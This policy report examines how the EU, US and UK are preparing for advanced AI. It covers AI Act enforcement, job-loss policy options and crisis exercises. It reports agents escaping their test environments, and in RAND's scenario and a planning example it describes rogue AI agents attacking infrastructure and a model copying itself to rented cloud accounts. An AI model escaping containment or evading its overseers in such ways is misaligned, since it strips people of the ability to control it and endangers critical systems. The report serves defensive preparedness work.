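The Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office, which it set up in 2024. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines these models as ones that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This is a far lower standard than AGI, so the law applied to existing models from the start.

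All developers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

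These duties took effect in August 2025, and the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about models with systemic risk. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents had happened in Europe.

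Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she explains that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Companies cannot report incidents they do not know about, so the law would work better if it also led them to monitor their agents closely enough to notice an escape.

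The Office is also short of testers, and the Commission gained the right to inspect models before it had built much capacity to do so. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. AISI has roughly three times as many technical staff. The Commission's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI includes support for an EU capacity to evaluate models, but only in 2027, according to a summary by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association.

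The same plan promised a blueprint by the end of 2026 for giving Europeans access to the best AI tools for cyber defence. Euronews (2026) objected that the Commission could offer little beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate access with American companies. The AI Act would not help with a model that its developer withholds from Europe, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain.

### Europe's attempts to reach the frontier

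Two European projects share the name "Frontier AI Initiative". The Commission announced one in October 2025. It would bring companies and universities together, hold competitions to develop open models and give the winners free time on public supercomputers. France, Germany and the Commission announced the other at a summit in November, with the explicit aim of competing at the frontier. The organisers had not published details of either project by the end of November.

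In April 2026 the AI Office gathered more than 100 experts to advise on the Commission's initiative. They warned that the next one to two years could be decisive and called computing power and energy the most urgent needs, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The findings are not the Commission's official position, but it has promised to rank the recommendations by priority.

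The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories" for 2027 or 2028. These large computing centres would have about 500,000 advanced chips in total, whereas OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. A broader programme, InvestAI, aims to raise €200 billion, but only about €7 billion of that is new public money.

Outside experts have proposed much more. In September 2026 a group that included Margrethe Vestager, a former EU competition commissioner, and the economist Philippe Aghion published a "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe". Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) reports that the group wants the EU to commit €100 billion, attract €1.5 trillion from private investors and raise Europe's share of computing power from 5 to 15 percent by 2030. Monika Schnitzer, also a member, estimated that 45 gigawatts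 of extra electricity would be needed, according to Kronen Zeitung's *Experten-Papier*.

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, adopted the same 15 percent target in a blueprint he gave von der Leyen on 30 November. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* notes that his proposals are advisory and open for consultation until 22 January 2027.

The target is harder to reach than it sounds because the rest of the world is also adding capacity. If global capacity quadruples by 2030, Europe has to multiply its own by twelve to triple its share. Snabe would therefore rather use AI in Europe's factories, hospitals and farms than concentrate on building the largest models. This is sensible economic policy, but it would leave Europe dependent on foreign developers for the most capable systems.

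### Functions without an owner

By December 2026 the Commission had taken on several of the functions in the RAND Europe proposal. Other functions were the responsibility of national governments or of no one.

| Function | Owner | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Following frontier models and incidents | AI Office | A mandate for defence and national security |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | AI Office | Enough testers |
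| Expanding computing power | Commission, governments and investors | Most of the money |
| Securing access to foreign models | Commission, for cyber defence | An arrangement for other uses |
| Negotiating international rules | Commission, through the G7, G20 and UN | American support |
| Preparing armed forces and intelligence agencies | Each national government | A clear way to act jointly |
| Setting triggers for emergency decisions on AGI | Nobody | Agreed triggers and deadlines |
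| Choosing between conflicting goals | Nobody | The study that RAND Europe proposed |

The EU's general crisis plan, the Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, could fill part of the gap in emergency decisions. It covers all hazards, from floods to armed attack, and provides for joint exercises, stockpiles and a crisis hub in the Commission. It also advises households to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. These measures would help after an AI-driven attack on the power grid, but they do not include instructions on when officials should disconnect a model or who should call its developer. Vestager and her colleagues recommend building AI threats into crisis plans, which would be a fairly easy way to add those instructions.

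The lack of anyone to choose between goals may be more serious. Snabe wants simpler rules, the AI Office wants thorough tests and national treasuries want to limit spending. Each can pursue a sensible policy without considering what the others need. On 18 November, a member of Vestager's group presented the strategy to the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. But the Board cannot decide how much Europe should spend on data centres.

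### How Brussels and Paris divide the work

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, but national security remains the responsibility of member states. In late 2025, France was the only member state with an AI safety institute. Its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence (INESIA) is a partnership of existing state bodies, supervised jointly by the national security secretariat and a department of the economy ministry. INESIA can work on security questions that are outside the AI Office's remit.

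Suppose a model on sale in Europe proves able to break into the control systems of power stations. The AI Office could demand the developer's test results, examine the model and restrict it in all 27 countries. It could not investigate which foreign intelligence service was already using the model against French power stations, or decide whether the French armed forces should stop using it. Those tasks would fall to the French government. INESIA could test the model against French systems, but the AI Act gives it no power to order the developer to make changes.

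Each side would therefore need the other's findings quickly, and some of the French findings would be secret. Negele and colleagues found no clear mechanism for joint action in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Critics also worry that INESIA's structure encourages rivalry between its members and that its budget is less secure than AISI's.

Germany would find the same emergency harder to handle. In late 2025 it had AI specialists in the Chancellery, at least five ministries and several agencies, but no equivalent of INESIA, so the AI Office would first have to work out whom to contact.

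Member states can pass AI regulations by a qualified majority, but tax measures and the EU's long-term budget need unanimity, so one government can block a plan that the other 26 support. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* criticises finance ministers for protecting national control of capital markets and energy ministers for defending fragmented grids. France has announced €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, which is quicker than waiting for the rest of the EU. If every large country did the same, Europe might end up with several medium-sized computing centres and none big enough to train a frontier model.

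### Is regulation a form of preparation?

Some groups argue that the AI Act is the EU's preparedness plan, provided the Commission uses it. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society, two other organisations and the AI researcher Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, from requests for information to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they argued that models that year had acquired dangerous hacking abilities, and that AI systems had attacked European computers after people lost control of the systems. They also argued that the Act gives the EU a legal right to information and a way to act on it, both of which American and British officials lack.

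The reply is that the rules act on developers and do little for the people who have to deal with an attack, since fining a developer does not get a hospital's computers working again. The letter also concedes that the most demanding duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer has used. Regulation therefore counts as preparation only to the extent that the AI Office has the staff to verify what companies tell it.

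Others think regulation holds back the capacity Europe needs. Snabe names simpler rules as one of four conditions for his blueprint, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). Under data protection law, for example, a company that collected data for one service cannot freely reuse it to train a model. In June 2024, Meta paused AI training on European users' data after a complaint and pressure from the Irish regulator. American developers have faced fewer such restrictions.

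Defenders of the Act can answer that its strictest rules for models apply to only a handful of developers, most of them foreign, and that Europe's main shortages are of electricity, chips and capital. In *Back to the future*, the European Council on Foreign Relations cites Dublin, where the authorities have stopped new data centres until 2028 because there is too little capacity to supply them. The EU has also shown that it can relax some rules and keep others. In July 2026 it postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, until December 2027 or later, but left the duties for frontier models in force.

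This answer is a stronger defence of the frontier rules than of European regulation in general. Approval for a new data centre takes about 48 months on average, so a company that applied in December 2026 could expect permission in December 2030, Europe's deadline for reaching its 15 percent target. Faster permits would help far more than weaker safety tests, and would not require taking any powers from the AI Office.

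## Government plans for jobs if AI can do most office work

The American and British governments have begun to collect better data on AI and employment, and to teach workers how to use AI. By December 2026, however, neither appeared to have created a benefit or a tax that would take effect if AI replaced a large share of office workers, although economists and AI companies had proposed many of both. Which ones a country needs depends on how many jobs disappear and how quickly, and neither is clear from the employment figures for 2026.

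### American programmes

In 2024, Biden's Council of Economic Advisers compared the tasks in each occupation with what AI could do. It estimated that about a tenth of American workers had jobs that were highly exposed to AI and not very demanding.

A job's exposure to AI is a poor guide to layoffs. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, points out that automating one task can make a worker's other tasks more valuable, and that cheaper output can increase demand enough to keep everyone employed. Jobs with few core tasks are easier to automate than jobs that combine judgement, strategy and dealing with clients.

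Trump's AI Action Plan told the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub with the government's statistical agencies to continuously measure AI's effects on jobs, publish regular analyses and plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". The plan also recommended using existing funds to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes two risks the hub could reduce: that officials might be unprepared for job losses, and that a shortage of skilled people might slow the adoption of AI.

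By early June 2026, the Department of Labor's chief innovation officer had promised the hub in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*. He said companies had agreed to share data they had never given the government before. In July, a year after the action plan, the department's official web page, *AI workforce hub*, still described the hub in the future tense. GovCIO Media's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* describes literacy tools and hiring guidance. These are useful but do not replace the scenario planning. It is unclear whether the department has published any of the promised research.

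Government work on training has moved faster. The US Department of Labor released an AI literacy framework in February 2026 and, for some grants, began asking applicants how they would teach AI skills. In April it signed an agreement with the National Science Foundation. ExecutiveGov's *DOL, NSF Partner on AI-Ready Workforce Initiative* reports funding of up to $224 million for as many as 56 state and territory hubs, or $4 million each.

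The US Department of Labor reasons that AI will mostly change jobs rather than eliminate them. In MeriTalk's *DOL's Sonderling Touts AI Literacy as Key to Workforce Readiness*, Deputy Secretary Keith Sonderling criticised "doom and gloom" about job losses and argued that people who understood AI would fear it less. If AI does mostly change jobs, AI literacy is a sensible priority. But if AI can do most office work, a clerk who uses it well may still lose their job to a colleague who uses it to do the work of five people.

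### Britain's AI Economics Institute

Britain launched its AI and the Future of Work Unit on 28 January 2026, with a panel of experts from business and trade unions. The unit was to advise ministers on when new policies should start (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). On the same day, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledged that existing evidence was not yet enough to answer many of the most important policy questions.

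In June the unit became part of a new AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department and modelled on AISI. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs it. More than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share data on how they use AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). LinkedIn provides data on skills and hiring. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate, though their joint statement does not commit them to provide any particular dataset.

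The institute's plans include scenarios for employment, prices and the public finances. These would help the Treasury, which would have to pay for any large new benefit. But the founding documents don't state a budget, and the institute cannot set policy. Six weeks after the institute opened, Burnham dissolved the technology department, one of the institute's two parent bodies.

At an event in February, Johnson said that AI was not on a "pro-worker" path and suggested that governments offer prizes for tools that make people's expertise more valuable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026). His model was the $1 million prize that the Pentagon's research agency offered for a self-driving car in 2004. His aim is compatible with the government's ambition to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 if companies adopt tools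 that help their staff, but tools that replace staff may save money faster.

Britain also wants to train 10 million workers, nearly a third of its workforce, in AI skills this decade. The UK government reported that the programme delivered 1 million courses between June 2025 and January 2026. At that rate, 10 million courses would take about six years. The number of courses doesn't show whether they helped anyone keep a job or find a better one.

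### The employment evidence in 2026

American unemployment was around 4.1 percent in September 2026, kept down partly by hiring in health care, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). By some counts, advertisements for entry-level jobs had fallen by as much as 73 percent in four years. Yet 52 percent of senior executives in an Accenture survey expected AI to increase entry-level hiring.

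Studies of young workers disagree too. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they saw no widespread displacement. Earlier that year, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, and only tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. A Danish study using data from 2023 and 2024 found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations.

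Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Statistics on unemployment by occupation usually classify people by their last job. They don't count a graduate who has never worked as a programmer as an unemployed programmer, and that graduate may take another job or return to university. Employment of young programmers then falls without any programmer becoming unemployed. The Stanford approach is better at detecting this, but it has more trouble separating the effects of AI from other causes, such as higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic.

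Employment figures may also fail to show AI's first effects on workers. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. For example, a company might keep its accountants but stop giving them raises.

Slow adoption may explain why most of the labour market still looks normal. Accenture and Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimated that AI could already automate or assist with 41 percent of work tasks, but Fuller said only about a third of companies' AI experiments succeed. He expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialised agents arrive.

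Some economists expect large job losses. Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, said that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim 2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning*). Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, expects significant job losses over a couple of decades but thinks most of the people affected will find other work.

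Better reporting would help settle some of the uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs. The Senate bill *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would require companies to disclose layoffs related to AI, but Congress had not passed it by February 2026. The disclosures would need careful definitions, because a company can blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

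### What a fall in employment would cost

Job losses would reduce tax revenue just when more people needed help. About two-thirds of American federal revenue comes from payroll and income taxes on labour, according to RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026). The government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so these taxes raised roughly $3.5 trillion.

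Suppose the people who lose work earn average wages, pay average taxes and find no new job.

| Fall in employment | Revenue lost per year | Share of all federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $70 billion | 1.3 percent |
| 10 percent | $350 billion | 6.7 percent |
| 15 percent | $520 billion | 10 percent |

The 2 percent case matches a scenario by Elmendorf and two colleagues in which AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time. The other two cases are based on estimates, cited by RAND, that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of working hours over ten to fifteen years. A loss of $350 billion would have increased the 2025 deficit of about $1.8 trillion by nearly a fifth, before any extra spending on benefits.

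The loss is probably smaller than the table shows, because many people would find other work and the government could still tax the money employers saved on wages. An unmarried worker earning $80,000 generates about $21,000 in federal payroll and income taxes. If the employer replaced that worker and kept the whole $80,000 as profit, the 21 percent corporate tax would recover $16,800. In practice, the employer would spend part of the saving on AI and deduct the cost, and the AI company could deduct its spending on data centres. Britain would probably recover less than the United States, because much of the profit would go to foreign developers.

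The government would also lose far more tax revenue per job if AI replaced well-paid lawyers than if it replaced junior clerks, because income tax takes a larger share of high earnings.

### Help for people who lose work

Retraining is suited to a shock where some occupations shrink while others are short of staff. It takes months, and it can't help much if AI is also learning to do the new job. In *No-Regrets Bets*, Fain (2026) reports that the workforce researcher Rachel Lipson called for policies to help people early in their careers even if the AI shock turns out to be limited.

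**Wage insurance** pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job. A worker who goes from $70,000 to $50,000 might receive half the gap, or $10,000 a year, for two years. This gives people a reason to accept work quickly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* describes the evidence from existing programmes as promising, and Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* calculates the costs of a related scheme. Wage insurance alone pays nothing to people who cannot find a job, so it becomes less useful as job losses grow.

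**Income support** covers people who have lost work. Unemployment insurance already does this, but usually for a limited time. A negative income tax would last as long as someone's earnings stayed low. The government sets a guaranteed amount and withdraws part of it as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $16,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, a person with no earnings gets the full amount, a person who earns $12,000 gets a payment of $10,000, and payments stop at earnings of $32,000. Spending rises automatically when earnings fall, which is valuable in a large shock. If the shock is sudden, the tax office would need to know what people earned last month, because last year's tax returns would show their earlier, higher salaries.

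### Taxes on capital and public wealth funds

To pay for a larger benefit, a government needs revenue that does not depend on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that as owners of capital come to receive nearly all income, the most a government can raise by taxing labour approaches zero as a share of the economy. For example, if workers receive 60 percent of national income and the state takes 30 percent of that, it raises 18 percent of national income. If workers' share falls to 20 percent, the same tax raises only 6 percent.

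Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on taxing consumption, which collects money from people who live on profits as well as wages, and later on taxing AI capital. Where possible, they would tax "rents", meaning returns above what an investor needs to go ahead. If a company would build a data centre for an 8 percent return and earns 20 percent, taxing the extra 12 points wouldn't stop the project. Rents are difficult to tax because only the company knows what return it would have accepted.

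*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. A country that imports its AI could collect this surcharge even if it could not tax the developer's profits. But a company that ran a downloaded model on its own computers might avoid the tax. RAND recommends broad reforms that target outcomes instead of particular technologies. Its options include lower payroll taxes for employers, a federal value-added tax and higher taxes on capital gains. Cutting payroll taxes would make it cheaper to keep people employed, but the government would lose revenue until another tax replaced it.

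A public wealth fund would own shares or other assets and pay citizens a dividend. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of redistributing income and capital if AGI takes most people's jobs. Owning capital could give people a more secure claim than a benefit that a later government can cut. However, a useful fund has to be very large. Paying each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year from a 4 percent return would take $8.5 trillion, more than a year and a half of federal revenue. A fund also takes time to set up and start paying. Alaska created its oil fund in 1976 and paid the first dividend in 1982.

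| Policy | If losses are small | If losses are large | If losses are sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Useful where other jobs are open | Too few jobs to train for | Most courses finish too late |
| Wage insurance | Probably the best fit | Misses people who find no work | Helps if it already exists |
| Negative income tax | Expensive for the problem | Pays more as earnings fall | Needs up-to-date income data |
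| Taxes on capital | Little need for new ones | Replace part of the lost revenue | Slow to pass and collect |
| Public wealth fund | Small but harmless dividend | Valuable if the fund is big enough | No help unless it already exists |

### What the developers propose

The companies building these systems have published some of the most ambitious plans. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, from April 2026, calls for higher taxes on capital, possible taxes on automated labour, stronger safety nets and a public wealth fund, according to MPost's *AGI Is Here, And The Clock Is Ticking*. The OpenAI paper also proposes trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay. If AI reduced the hours of work a company needed by 20 percent, the company could keep all its staff by cutting their week from 40 hours to 32. Workers would gain free time, but profits would be lower than if the company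 had dismissed people.

Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), published in July 2026, evaluates eleven policy options by their effects on people's welfare and agency, their feasibility, and how well they would work across different scenarios. The last test is the most useful for a government that doesn't know how many jobs will be lost. A separate DeepMind paper with the same title assesses 24 measures in scenarios ranging from a mild shock to an economy that barely needs human labour. It favours a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated system of multiple agents produced its assessments, so they are weaker evidence than a trial with real households.

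OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in the debate. Taxes and benefits that compensate people for losing their jobs make rapid automation easier to defend, and OpenAI's proposed "Right to AI" would put more products like its own in schools and small businesses. Neither company's plan centres on limiting automation. However, their proposals to tax capital would cost their own shareholders money, which makes them harder to dismiss as marketing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also commits $200 million to a fund for trials and evaluations of public policies. Governments could use the results more confidently if independent researchers designed the trials and published all the results.

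### Whether to wait for clearer data

One argument for waiting is that unemployment is low. A new capital tax could discourage investment that would have raised wages, and a permanent income guarantee would be very expensive if most displaced workers soon found other jobs. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven and that targeted policies that adapt to them are better than sweeping intervention. Waiting also lets governments see which occupations need help.

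Waiting is less attractive if the data will give little warning. Elmendorf says that AI's effect on the labour market so far has "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years. This weakens both confident predictions of mass unemployment and any reassurance drawn from today's figures. Job losses may also come in bursts. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related losses happen in the first year of a recession, when tax revenue is already falling. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* concludes that uncertainty about the pace of losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

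In *Betting On Humans*, Leicht and Ball argue that political choices will help determine how much work remains for people. On that view, a government that keeps taxing wages heavily while it waits for employment data is already encouraging companies to automate, which will affect the data.

Governments could start now on monthly income records, better layoff data and trials of wage insurance, because these are fairly cheap and take time to set up. To deal with some of the uncertainty, legislators could pass a large permanent benefit in advance and set the conditions that would start it, such as a 3 percent fall in office employment within a year. The conditions should probably include wages too, because if Imas is right, pay will fall before employment does.

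## Crisis exercises and tests of readiness

The emergencies that worry AGI planners most have not happened, so nobody can judge a government by how it handled them. One way to test readiness is to put officials through a simulated crisis and see where they get stuck. Another is to list what a government would have to do in many different crises and check which of those things it can already do. Both are better tests than counting committees, testers and written plans, because a government can have all of these and still not know who may order a data centre to disconnect.

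### RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises

RAND used its "Day After" method in studies of nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. RAND calls the AGI version Infinite Potential. By about October 2025, RAND had run 52 of these exercises using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

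Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so busy officials can take part. Ten to sixteen people usually play the president's senior security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them on the crisis, a facilitator leads their discussion of how to respond, and the situation then changes, usually for the worse. Notetakers record the questions the players could not answer and the tools and plans they wished they had.

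*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group consisted entirely of people with government experience, while another had nine junior analysts among its twelve members.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. The players must decide whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. A week later they learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

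All four groups struggled to decide who was responsible, because different answers led to incompatible policies. If China had attacked, players wanted a forceful response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

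The players also had trouble turning decisions into action. Every group wanted to shut down dangerous machines, but players did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, with ideas ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks it needed to coordinate a response.

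Players disagreed about whether the government should encourage citizens to destroy robots themselves, since that might remove a threat or wreck equipment needed for recovery. Every group wanted a communication line to Beijing set up in advance. The two governments agreed on one in September 2026, though they have not said publicly what counts as an incident.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Players needed a way to check such claims. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

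Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

### What role-play can and cannot show

Exercises are good at revealing missing information and unclear authority. If a former deputy secretary asks which agency can disconnect a factory and no participant knows, that is useful evidence about the government, even though the scenario is fictional.

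The RAND exercise is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis. RAND wrote the scenario in advance and emphasised loss of control because the potential harm was so large, so the exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is. Players can also ask for any capability without paying for it, so their requests are a poor guide to what a government should buy first. A two-hour discussion also leaves out the exhaustion and confusion of a crisis that lasts for weeks.

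RAND may give future groups a capability that earlier groups lacked, such as rapid attribution, to explore whether it helps. That would test the capability more than the government, which an unannounced drill would test more directly. For example, an inspector could call a duty officer at three in the morning and time how long it takes to reach someone at a cloud company who can suspend an account. If it took nine hours, the arrangement would plainly have failed, whereas a discussion rarely produces such a clear result.

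### Exercises that governments helped to run

In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI and invited people from government, universities and business. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that governments start planning immediately for the most challenging scenarios, though it describes its findings as preliminary. It doesn't show how well Canada's own departments would cope.

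Britain's AISI helped develop exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with RAND Europe and the Canadian research institute Mila. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the lessons on 1 July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each country, fifteen to twenty officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

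The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They also lacked a basic survey of which systems were most exposed to attack, so they could not decide what to protect first.

Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state had funded. Britain could face the same conflict over companies in its Sovereign AI Fund. But Shamir and colleagues point out that public money also gives a government leverage, because the government can make funding or purchases conditional on receiving information.

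### Capability-based planning

Each of these exercises tests a government against a single crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to plan for many crises at once. It starts from what a government must be able to do, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of each crisis with much confidence. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, by contrast, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year.

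The method has four steps.

1. **Collect varied scenarios.** The researchers chose four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type they asked three either-or questions, such as whether anyone intends the harm. Three questions give eight possible combinations (2 × 2 × 2), and the team looked for scenarios to fit them. It ended up with just under 30.
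2. **List the capabilities.** Each one combines an action with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". The list has 65 entries.
3. **Score each capability in each scenario.** The scorers ask whether the capability is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness and the harm done by using it, each from 1 to 3.
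4. **Apply a decision rule.** A government chooses what matters most to it, and the scores show which capabilities to build first.

The either-or questions are meant to prevent a lopsided set of scenarios. Of the 15 national scenarios that American emergency planners used in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was biased towards terrorism.

The choice of decision rule can determine whether a capability passes. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it is needed, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for harm. For example, shutting down a region's data centres might stop a rogue model (effectiveness 3) but harm patients far from the danger (harm 3). The shutdown would fail the no-regret rule because of its harm score. It would pass the "worst-case" rule, which ignores harm, if the threat were existential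 and nothing else would stop it.

The team has scored only 13 of the 65 capabilities, so its findings are tentative. It judged that a government would generally have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Loss of control was the hardest type of crisis to improvise for, and cyberattacks were the easiest. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities and would fail if any one of them was missing. If each of the 12 independently had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all 12 worked would be only 28 percent.

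Getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But under a rule that counts only capabilities able to stop the crisis, mobilising institutions passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing models already in use passed in 32 percent. A government that built only the popular, inexpensive capabilities might coordinate well but have no way to end the emergency.

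The researchers scored the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and they say they treat the rankings as tentative. The method also identifies only the capabilities a government needs, so someone still has to check which ones it has. Britain already checks this for other emergencies. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for faults in the results. The Cabinet Office led that assessment, but no body is responsible for identifying the capabilities needed across departments in an AI crisis.

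### One scenario from first warning to recovery

One of the paper's examples is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Suppose the developer is American and the computers are in the United States, Britain and Germany. The crisis might unfold like this:

| Time | What happens | What governments need |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | The model copies itself to three rented accounts | A way to detect large, unusual transfers from a developer |
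| Monday, 11:00 | An engineer notices, and the company calls Washington | A staffed line and an agency in charge |
| Monday, 15:00 | Experts confirm that the copies are running | People who can examine the model, and a threshold for declaring an emergency |
| Monday, 20:00 | Officials tell the cloud companies to suspend the accounts | Legal powers, and contacts in all three countries |
| Wednesday | Another copy turns up on hacked university computers | A way to find and remove every copy |
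| The next few weeks | The universities reconnect their systems | Clean backups and an independent review |

To score the ability to cut off computing power, Mengesha and colleagues would look for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government knows enough to act, and the action can reach its target. At 02:00 the need exists, but no official knows. By 15:00 all three conditions hold. Every known copy is on a rented account, so the effectiveness score might be 3. By Wednesday it might be 2, because suspending the accounts would no longer stop every copy.

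An unprepared government would therefore have less than two days to find a legal power, identify the computers and reach the right officials in London and Berlin. It would probably need longer, so governments should prepare this capability in advance.

In the United States, the 11:00 call would depend largely on the company's goodwill. The White House has told companies to report incidents, but in late 2026 it was still considering whether to make reporting a legal duty. California has required reports since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The Future Society objects that reporting an incident does not amount to responding to it. It says no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, so the officials who took the call would have to work out the next steps themselves.

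### Detecting, containing and recovering from a loss of control

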